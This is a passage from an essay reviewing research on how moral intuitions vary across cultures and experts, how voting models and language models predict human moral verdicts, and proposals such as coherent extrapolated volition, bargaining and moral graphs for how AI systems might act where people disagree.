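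Neither list can settle the argument, because Knobe was looking for similarities, and Stich and Machery included only studies that reported a difference. A statistically significant difference can also matter very little. If 51% of 5,000 people in one country approve of an act and 54% of 5,000 in another do, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but two people from different countries would disagree about as often as two from the same country. Stich and Machery say the effects on their list range from small to considerably larger, but they don't give the sizes. They do make the good point that the studies Knobe cites as failing to replicate all come from two provocative papers, and that nobody, as far as they knew, had tried to replicate his own cross-cultural and developmental examples.

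In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replies that many studies on the other side's list show similarity as well as difference. The trolley data from 42 countries show how both sides can be right. Countries differ in how many people would flip the switch, but support falls from the switch case to the loop case in every country, and by roughly the same amount in most. Whether a study finds cultural difference or similarity can therefore depend on whether it compares levels of support or the effect of changing the case.

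Groups sometimes judge a story differently because they hold different beliefs about its characters. Knobe describes a study by Robbins and colleagues that tested the side-effect pattern in several societies. In some of them the pattern was reversed, and people were more likely to say that a High Chief had helped on purpose than that he had harmed on purpose. The researchers suspected that deference to chiefs caused the reversal, so they gave people in Samoa and Vanuatu a version about a commoner. Participants were then much less inclined to call the help intentional. The groups may therefore have the same idea of what it means to do something on purpose, even though they answered differently about the original story.

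This won't explain away every difference. Researchers asked more than 5,000 people in 21 places about free will, using two kinds of story. In one, the universe is deterministic, meaning that earlier events fix everything that happens. In the other, a person couldn't have done otherwise, but only because of an arrangement that never had to come into play. Switching from one story to the other changed people's answers less in Asia than elsewhere. Knobe accepts that this is a real cultural difference, and it is a difference in how much changing the case affects people's answers, not just in the overall level of those answers.

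Knobe also reanalysed the answers about the deterministic universe alone. Overall, 47% said that a person in it could have free will and 53% said they could not. The split was similar in every region, so disagreement within each region was close to its maximum.

Knobe (2021), *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, proposes that such splits arise because two psychological processes pull everyone in opposite directions, and that this tension is much the same everywhere. Some evidence supports this. Among both Asian participants and others, people who do better on a test of overriding their first thoughts are more likely to say that determinism rules out free will. If this explanation is right, the deterministic universe divides people because they feel a conflict about it, as with the footbridge. The false-hospital story about Paul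 and his wife is also peculiar, but most people everywhere agree about it.

Knobe suggests that culture may have little influence on questions people rarely discuss. Parents talk to their children about morality and religion, but not about whether someone in a deterministic universe has free will. If Knobe is right, strangeness could make different cultures agree more, because none of them has taught its members an answer. That would fit the wide gaps between countries over divorce and drinking. But most of Knobe's examples concern knowledge, intention or free will, and a strange moral case may still remind people of rules their culture taught them.

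### Does the order of the cases matter less to experts?

Machery criticizes judgments about unusual situations partly for depending on irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases. In Kneer and Hannikainen's experiment, people who read about the oxygen tank before the fire engine were more willing to redirect help in both cases than people who read about the fire engine first. Judgments also depend on whether people see the options together. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found that people who have to choose between two harmful acts prefer the one that saves more lives, even though they find it more aversive.

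Some philosophers reply, in what is known as the expertise defence, that these results come from amateurs and that people with training would do better. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some pairs were trolley-type dilemmas. Others concerned moral luck, as when two drivers are equally careless but only one hits somebody.

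The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. In a second paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the order effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were as susceptible as the rest.

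These results count against the idea that people only need practice. Philosophers are familiar with trolley problems, so if unfamiliarity caused the order effect, it should have been smaller for them. Order effects also appeared in cases about careless driving, an ordinary subject, which suggests that they aren't specific to strange cases. They may not be a sign of confusion either. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may feel they must also condemn killing a man by flipping a switch, to be consistent.

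Training can also make experts' judgments differ from other people's. Stich and Machery describe two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, in which philosophers' judgments about whether someone knows something differed dramatically from those of both laypeople and academics in other fields. One explanation Starmans and Friedman consider is that studying philosophy creates an "echo chamber". If so, experts who agree about a strange case may only have learned the same answer, and their agreement wouldn't show that the public would reach that answer after more thought.

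### Wavering that looks like disagreement

If half of a sample says yes, the sample may contain two camps with firm and opposite views, or everyone may be answering at random. Two randomly chosen people would disagree 50% of the time either way, so a single survey can't distinguish the two. Asking everyone again later would, because people with firm views would repeat their answers and people answering at random would change theirs half the time.

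Suppose that everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, for no good reason. The same person would then contradict themselves in 18% of retests. The next table shows what this would do to a yes-or-no survey:

| Share whose settled view is yes | Share who say yes | True chance that two people disagree | Chance the survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 18% |
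| 90% | 82% | 18% | 30% |
| 70% | 66% | 42% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This kind of wavering creates a lot of apparent disagreement where people really agree, but almost none where they are really divided. So if strangeness made people waver, the effect would be clearest in strange cases with little conflict. In a survey about one such case, nearly everyone wanted self-driving cars to treat men and women equally, so hardly anyone can have been answering at random. The strangeness of the crash evidently didn't stop people from choosing the respectable answer, though that answer may have been easy to pick.

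A large order effect can add little to disagreement. If 80% of people approve of the switch when they see it first, and 60% approve when they see it after the push, then at least a fifth of people give an answer that depends on the order. If half the sample gets each order, the overall approval rate is 70%, and two random people disagree 42% of the time. Two people who saw the cases in the same order still disagree 40% of the time on average, so the order effect accounts for only 2 of the 42 percentage points.

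The remaining worry is that people waver mainly when they feel torn, in which case wavering could account for much of the disagreement about the footbridge. To measure this, researchers would need to give the same people the same ordinary and exotic dilemmas twice, with nothing relevant changing in between. The repeated tests in Nicaragua and with real shocks didn't do this, because the dilemma or the circumstances often changed before the second round.

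But people probably aren't all answering at random. Their answers to trolley questions helped predict their choices about other players' money years later, and people who score higher on the test of overriding first thoughts are more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Random answers would show neither pattern, so at least some people on each side of a trolley problem must have a lasting tendency to answer as they do.

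## Predicting human verdicts in new cases: voting models and language models

A machine built to follow human judgment will sometimes have to predict what people would say about a case that nobody has judged, based on what they have said about other cases. This can fail in two ways. People may largely agree about the new case while the machine predicts the opposite verdict, which better data or a better model could correct. Or people may be divided, so that there is no common verdict for any model to predict.

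Both failures lower a machine's accuracy, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy alone. If people split 70–30 over a case, a machine that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and it can't do better without information about that person. Support for pushing the man off the footbridge averaged 51% across 42 countries, so a machine with no information about where a person lived could hardly do better than guessing at random.

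### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed that a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should choose the outcome the public would vote for. The car would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle the matter. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
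2. Fit a model to each person's choices, giving a weight to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or dogs who die.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
4. In a new crash, use the average weights to score each available outcome, and choose the one with the highest score.

The first step used 18.3 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website. Each outcome had 23 features. Averaging the models saves time, since a car can't run a million models just before a crash.

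On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. So averaging lost little information. But Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't check the result against real votes, because nobody knows how those 1.3 million people would vote on a new crash.

The individual models may not be very accurate, because each is based on only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 voters and 20 features, the models identified the true winner among five options 75% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 88% of the time with 100. Errors about individuals should partly cancel out among a million voters, and Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work that improved accuracy by training each model partly on other voters' data. This helps with random errors, but not with errors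 that most of the models share.

### Three voters and a new crash

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge many crashes of two kinds. In one, the car can spare either two people or one. In the other, it can spare either a person who is crossing legally or a jaywalker. All three usually spare the two people and the person crossing legally, but some do so more consistently than others.

The method treats each choice as partly random, and gives a larger weight to a feature that a voter follows more consistently. It reads the weight off a standard bell curve, so that 50% consistency gives a weight of 0 and 90% gives 1.28. Now a new crash sets the features against each other, and the car must hit either two jaywalkers or one person crossing legally. Each voter's score for sparing the jaywalkers is the weight on an extra life minus the weight on crossing legally:

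| Voter | Spares two over one | Weight on an extra life | Spares legal over jaywalking | Weight on crossing legally | Score for sparing the two jaywalkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 1.28 | 70% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Ben | 80% | 0.84 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Chloe | 70% | 0.52 | 90% | 1.28 | −0.76 |
| Average | | 0.88 | | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The models predict that Ana and Ben would spare the jaywalkers and Chloe would not, so voters who agreed on both kinds of training case would split 2–1 on the new one. The summary model matches the majority here, but it can differ, because averaging gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. If Chloe had spared the person crossing legally 98% of the time instead of 90%, her weight on crossing legally would be 2.05 and the average would be 0.94, more than the 0.88 for an extra life. The car would then hit the two jaywalkers, although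 two of the three voters would still want it to spare them.

If all three had given exactly the same answers in training, the method could not have told them apart and would have predicted that they would also agree about the new crash. The same problem would arise with Maya and Tom in a world where harm and rule-breaking nearly always go together. A machine can learn how people trade off two considerations only from cases where the two conflict. The Moral Machine has many such cases because its software often generated the groups at random, so it is much better training data than a list of obvious wrongs.

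The method can also mispredict verdicts on which everyone agrees. It adds up the weights of everyone in a group, so sparing ten dogs counts ten times as much as sparing one. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.5 for a person and 0.1 for a dog. Sixteen dogs would then outweigh a person, even if every voter would save the person over any number of dogs. No group on the website had more than five members, so this mistake couldn't show up in the training data. Verdicts on other new cases may depend on something that isn't among the 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm.

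### What averaging does to a minority

Combining models of individuals would raise a further problem even if each model were perfect. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights, and asked how often the smaller group would get its way when the two groups disagreed.

They picture each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows the relative importance of each feature. If the features are uncorrelated, the share of cases in which two groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Maya's and Tom's arrows are about 44 degrees apart, so they disagree on 24% of such cases. The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows and closer to the majority's. When the groups disagree, the share of cases the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow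 and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

Suppose 70% of people have Maya's weights and 30% have Tom's. The same method, adjusted for the correlation between harm and rule-breaking, gives these results:

| Correlation between harm and rule-breaking | Cases in which the groups disagree | Share of those that Tom's group wins | All cases in which Tom's group loses |
|---|---|---|---|
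| 0.9 | 6% | 30% | 4% |
| 0 | 24% | 29% | 17% |
| −0.9 | 67% | 21% | 53% |

In the first row, Tom's group rarely disagrees with the majority and wins about its proportional share of disputes. If we then apply the same summary model to cases like those in the last row, its verdict goes against Tom's group more than half the time, though nobody's values have changed. The minority does even worse when the groups want nearly opposite things. With arrows 150 degrees apart, a 30% minority would win only about 13% of disputes.

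Whether this is unfair depends on what averaging is compared with. Averaging treats Tom's group better than simple majority rule does, because the group would lose every dispute if the population voted on each case separately. Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with proportional influence. They note that a machine could achieve proportional influence by using the weights of one randomly chosen person, though this would ignore everyone else.

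They also show that people who could report their own weights would have a reason to exaggerate them. The majority could always exaggerate enough to move the average exactly where it wanted. Whenever neither group would want to change its strategy, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine would have found it difficult to exaggerate in this way, because they only chose between pictures of crashes and most had no idea that anyone might use their answers to program a car.

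*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that Edmond Awad had described the experiment as purely descriptive, yet he and two co-authors proposed using the data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about the change of purpose, but visitors who clicked through 13 crash scenarios out of curiosity might have taken more care over a real vote.

A more basic objection is that a majority can be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to researchers who had trained a language model on crowdsourced moral judgments, contrasts morality with a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale, but there is no scale for moral judgments. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on their answers could learn the prejudice. Averaging can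 remove mistakes that vary from person to person, but not one that most people share. This objection to obeying the prediction would apply even if the prediction were perfectly accurate.

### People who change their answers

Noothigattu's method treats each click as evidence of a lasting preference, but people don't always give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years they would gain and how long they had been waiting. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and only the layout changed.

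The study comes close to testing whether people disagree only because they waver when they feel torn. The last column of this table estimates how often two people would disagree if everyone always gave their usual answer. The estimate assumes that everyone wavers equally often.

| Pair of patients | Majority's share | Two people disagree | A person gives their usual answer | Two people would disagree without wavering |
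|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | Over 99% | About 1% | Over 99% | About 0% |
| First hard pair | 63% | 47% | 86% | 43% |
| Second hard pair | 53% | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| Third hard pair | 72% | 40% | 88% | 33% |

People wavered more on the hard pairs, but this accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement was between people who usually gave different answers.

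Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They also wavered more when the weights fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores, so they seem to have changed their minds mainly when their own reasons conflicted and were nearly balanced. Unfamiliarity alone didn't make people in this study waver. Few of them can ever have allocated a kidney, yet they were almost perfectly consistent about the easy pairs.

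Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas, in which 8–20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice some people to save others. That is similar to the rate of reversals on the hard kidney pairs, although the studies measured reversals differently. Trolley-type cases are surely stranger than organ waiting lists, so this is a little more evidence that strangeness by itself adds few reversals.

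People's inconsistent answers still limit what a model can learn. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a simple model to each session separately, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 78% for models of different people. The 83% figure understates how consistent people are, because much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

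Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed less, which suggests that some people's standards were shifting. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. The models' error rates were 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones, and their predictions for unstable participants got worse over time.

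The machine should ignore an odd answer that a participant gives because she is tired, but if her answers change because she has decided on reflection that past crimes shouldn't count against a patient, it should ignore her earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from a record of choices alone which has happened.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), another kidney study, found that models of individuals predicted people's choices better than models of the whole group did, as one would expect if people's priorities differ in lasting ways. But a hospital that has to choose one patient still needs a way to combine the individual models.

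### Language models on everyday quarrels

A language model can read a description of any case, however odd, and give a verdict without a list of 23 features. It draws on the vast amount of human writing it learned from. To use it for prediction, we need to know whether its verdicts match people's and what it does when people have no common verdict.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The researchers collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of whether the poster had behaved acceptably. To make it harder for models to answer from memory, they had a model reword each post and kept only the versions it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, and compared the share of "acceptable"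 verdicts from people with the share from the model. If 80% of the human verdicts and 95% of the model's were "acceptable", the gap was 0.15.

The gap was small when people nearly all agreed. It grew as they became more divided, reaching 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models where people split about evenly. A panel that pooled answers from several companies' models did slightly better, at about 0.3. Some of this gap is chance, because with about 32 human judgments per dilemma, even a model that matched the public perfectly would typically show a gap of about 0.1 on an evenly split case. The rest is mostly because models kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable". A gap of 0.34 on an even split means one verdict made up about 84% of the answers.

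This doesn't show that models are worse at predicting the majority's verdict when people are divided. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of only 0.05 when people split 95–5, but nearly 0.5 when they split almost evenly. Russo's measure therefore penalises a model for giving a firm verdict where people disagree, which is a problem if the model stands in for the public.

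The models' explanations were also less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of the people's. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, but the models relied more heavily on a few of them, above all autonomy, which made up 22.3% of their mentions and 5.5% of people's. Prompting models with values that people tend to raise on the topic improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%, so much of the gap seems to depend on how researchers prompt the models.

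All these dilemmas are ordinary ones about family, money and friends, so the study shows how models handle disagreement but not how they handle strange cases. If models also predict verdicts on exotic cases better when people agree, they should do well on torturing an alien and badly on the footbridge, because people agree about the first but not the second.

### When models agree and people don't

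*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that using several companies' models restores only a little of the missing variety. The researchers gave 25 models about 2,300 scenarios in which someone asks for advice, such as whether to speak up or hold back, and asked ten people which course of action they preferred in each. Where people split evenly, repeated answers from the same model still agreed more than 90% of the time on average. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, average agreement never fell below 83%. Someone who asks a second assistant about a divisive question will therefore usually get the same advice.

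The study also found that models made mistakes where people did agree. Some of the most capable models recommended the opposite of what people preferred in 15–20% of these cases, and small models did much worse. For example, the models tended to encourage people to express their emotions when the raters favoured composure. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because Taubenfeld and colleagues counted eight out of ten raters as a consensus, and ten people from an evenly divided population would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time.

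Both studies asked for the model's own verdict or advice, and Taubenfeld's team told the models to commit to one option. Such answers are poor evidence of how well a model can predict the public. A person who is certain that pushing the man is wrong may know that half the population disagrees, and a model that gives the same verdict 20 times might likewise be able to estimate how people would split.

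Models can also be neutral in one role and take sides in another. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas. When the models answered the questions directly and could choose a neutral option, they were fairly neutral. When they scored other answers or debated the question, they were much more likely to favour one side, even though models judging between two answers could declare a tie. Developers increasingly use models as judges to train other models, so a new model could learn a definite answer to a question on which people are evenly divided.

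### Does more reasoning help?

Unlike these studies, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) covers many exotic cases. Its 100 scenarios include trolley problems, harmless taboos and gene editing. Madur asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for verdicts with reasoning mode on and off. Without reasoning, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed. According to Madur, most of these 21 were cases that moral philosophers already consider contested.

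With reasoning, the figure for the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs out of 10. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The evidence that reasoning caused the overall increase is weak. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them without reasoning, so any second attempt would probably have produced a little more agreement. The increase also isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

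There were also no human answers to compare with. If reasoning brings five models closer to one verdict on a case that splits the public, it could make them worse at representing people. Telling people to reflect on the sizes of future populations changed their average answer without bringing their answers closer together.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

A new case often resembles an old one with a detail changed. A good predictor has to distinguish the details that matter to people from those that don't. Models seem to miss some details that matter and respond to some that don't.

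van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 forum dilemmas while keeping the conflict the same. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered four models' verdicts 7.5% of the time. This is mostly noise, since the models disagreed with themselves 4–13% of the time on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered the verdict 24.3% of the time. The way of asking mattered even more. Two formats that differed only in whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and in where its instructions appeared, produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. A third format gave the model the story with no instructions at all, and all three verdicts matched only 35.7% of the time.

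Model verdicts changed most in morally ambiguous cases, as people's did with the kidney patients. But the researchers didn't show the rewritten stories to people, and people may also judge a quarrel differently when someone other than the person at fault tells it. So van Nuenen and Sachdeva show that a model's verdict on a hard case is unreliable, but they don't show that it is less reliable than a person's.

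*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports the opposite mistake. Four models matched people's average judgments on 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study, which may have been in their training data. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that changed what the scenarios were about. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models judged the two campaigns about equally moral. People also condemned setting traps for stray cats but approved of setting them for rats.

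These were cases of the first failure, since people largely agreed and the models mispredicted their verdicts. The models included GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are now very old, and current ones may well distinguish a guilty prisoner from an innocent one. But the method is a good test of extrapolation, because a model that matches people on well-known scenarios may have learned only their answers and not their standards.

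How well a model predicts people's verdicts also depends on who they are. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models' verdicts with the majority verdicts of native speakers of six languages, who had answered in their own language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a yes-or-no test where the majority said yes to half the questions, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33. The models therefore seem to have learned very little about the Hindi speakers' verdicts, which a developer who tested only in English would miss.

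To measure extrapolation directly, researchers could write new ordinary and exotic cases, including some with little conflict, and collect human verdicts that are outside every model's training data. They could then have each model predict what share of a given population would call each act wrong. A prediction of an even split would be roughly right for the footbridge case but wrong for torturing the alien.

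## What an AI system could do where human judgments diverge

Even if an AI system correctly predicts that people will split evenly over a case, it still has to decide what to do. Several proposals address how it should act when people disagree, and they are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a digital mind called Iris asks the AI system that runs a data centre to make 10,000 copies of it. Iris describes its life as happy and expects the copies to be happy too. The copies would use electricity that a nearby town also wants, and they might one day ask for the right to vote. Some people would refuse the request because they think Iris feels nothing. Others accept that it feels but would still refuse, because they see no value in adding happy beings to the world or fear that the copies would outvote everyone else. Averaging people's judgments, as the models of voters on car crashes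 do, would help little here. If 60% of people want no copies and 40% want all 10,000, the average is 4,000, which neither group wants.

### What people would want on reflection

One proposal is for an AI system to act on what people would want after reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should begin with what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. In the paper's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to get the diamond.

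Most volitions are harder to work out than Fred's, and Yudkowsky names three ways they can be unclear. Spread is uncertainty about what a person would end up wanting. Muddle is contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. It would weigh the strength and clarity of those wishes as well as the number of people who held them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be offset by a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules might make the programmers' first design too hard to change, and that the rules belonged instead in a description of a good future world.

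In Iris's case, the dispute over whether it feels anything resembles Fred's mistake about the boxes, and people might stop disagreeing if they learned the answer. But no fact of that kind settles whether a world with more happy minds is better.

It is also unclear whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky starts from the people now alive, so Iris would get a say only if humans, on reflection, would give it one. If digital minds counted equally from the start, the copies would add 10,000 minds that probably favour copying, so making them would change who decides whether to make them.

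### Would reflection bring people together?

Yudkowsky's proposal can settle Iris's request only if people would agree enough after reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out the case that people would converge, then argue against it.

People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy. Many of their disputes are partly factual. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct factual and logical mistakes and help people reflect for far longer than they can now. Some readers of the essay's drafts found this so convincing that they thought even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

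MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them without sharing an ultimate aim. Once technology has provided both, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want may try to create very different lives. Social pressure also makes views look more alike than they otherwise would. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government.

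People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to two walkers who start from the same spot and are bound to be close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles. If their headings differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Alexander makes a similar comparison to train lines that share a track before they separate.

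The essay argues that moral convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth might be so alien that people who learned it wouldn't want to act on it. If there aren't, nothing forces people with different starting points to reach the same conclusions. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them.

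These arguments concern a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people come to want nearly the same ideal future. Deciding about Iris takes much less agreement. People who want incompatible futures might all allow ten copies, just as people with incompatible religions can agree on a speed limit. But disagreement about ideals can sometimes affect such decisions. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who would welcome a "worthy successor" to humanity. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could easily give opposite answers to Iris.

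Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher Forethought cites on this subject, doubts that reflection gives a single answer even for one person. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It urges him to fill the world with intricate machinery instead of happy puppies playing in the grass, but it can't explain the machinery's appeal to him. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or it may have gone badly wrong.

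It is also unclear which version of a person to consult. Someone who read the same books in a different order might become a different person, and choosing between the two versions requires the values that reflection was meant to supply. Carlsmith allows that a person's possible selves would agree on some things. Few of them, for example, would devote their lives to eating bricks. But someone might come to favour Iris's copies through one reasonable path of reflection and oppose them through another.

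Yudkowsky partly anticipates this in his design. The system is supposed to leave options open where people's wishes don't converge. Where those wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing. The dispute is therefore about how often the system would find anything to act on.

In the experiment on future populations, reflection didn't bring people's answers closer together. But the participants reflected alone and briefly, so we can't infer much from it about the effect of years of discussion with people who disagree.

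A better experiment would poll people about a request like Iris's before and after several days of deliberation, and do the same with a comparison group that received the same facts but didn't discuss them. If only the deliberating group's views moved closer together, the discussion must have had an effect that the facts alone did not.

### Terms that everyone could accept

People can make a deal without agreeing on values. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems look for the terms that everyone affected would accept in a fair negotiation. Ideally, each party does better under the deal than without it. One way to choose among such deals is to multiply the parties' gains and take the largest product, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution:

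Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Each Δu is one party's gain compared with what happens if there is no agreement. Here are invented gains for three deals with Iris, where refusing the request counts as zero for everyone:

| Deal | Iris | Company | Town | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 copies at once | 9 | 4 | −3 | 10 | Ruled out, since the town loses |
| 10,000 copies, and the company builds a new power supply | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
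| 500 copies that run on spare power and share their earnings with the town | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Adding up the gains favours the second deal, but multiplying them favours the third, because the product is larger when the gains are spread more evenly.

Nobody can work out the ideal deal for every decision, so Levine and colleagues suggest less demanding substitutes: a system can follow an existing rule, simulate the negotiation, or have real people negotiate. It should choose the method with the best expected result after accounting for the resources it uses. They consider real bargaining especially important in new situations that involve many parties, and mention citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public often deliberates on a particular case and recommends a policy. Iris's request seems to call for something similar.

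Levine and colleagues tested the less demanding methods on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the other half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and worse on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method for each case were usually accurate and wrote answers of medium length.

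The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, so the test doesn't show that the people affected would accept those answers. It also leaves out the hardest disputes, since even the difficult cases had a solution that benefited everyone. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create minds on request, for example, may not accept cheaper electricity in exchange for allowing it.

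Iris's request is also hard to handle with the formula. The copies would benefit from being made, but they won't exist if the parties fail to agree, so it isn't clear whether they should count as parties. If they do, which deal has the highest product can depend on the unit of measurement, which never happens when the list of parties is fixed. Suppose two existing parties gain 3 each, for a product of 9. Adding a copy that gains 0.5 lowers the product to 4.5, so the deal without the copy looks better. In units a tenth the size, the gains are 30, 30 and 5, and adding the copy raises the product from 900 to 4,500, so the deal with the copy looks better.

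MacAskill and Moorhouse see promise in trade between people with different values. If most people care little about digital minds and could improve those minds' lives cheaply, a minority who care a lot could pay them to do it. Such bargains are harder when people want incompatible things from the same resources, for example if two groups each want to devote the world to their own god. Bargaining also rewards threats. A person who doesn't care about digital minds could threaten to torture some unless those who do care pay. Forethought notes that the outcome also depends on who has power and what happens if talks fail. A company that could delete Iris tomorrow would be in a strong position to dictate terms.

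### Asking about values instead of verdicts

Perhaps people would agree more if researchers asked what they care about in a decision rather than which side they take. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask an AI system and said what the system should consider in its reply. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

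If a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the answer on a "values card". The system might help the girl make her own choice under one card and help her find people with more life experience under another.

Participants next read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for beating one that has itself beaten others. One value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top under this method, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

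About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The researchers had to leave only about 4% of conflicts between values unresolved.

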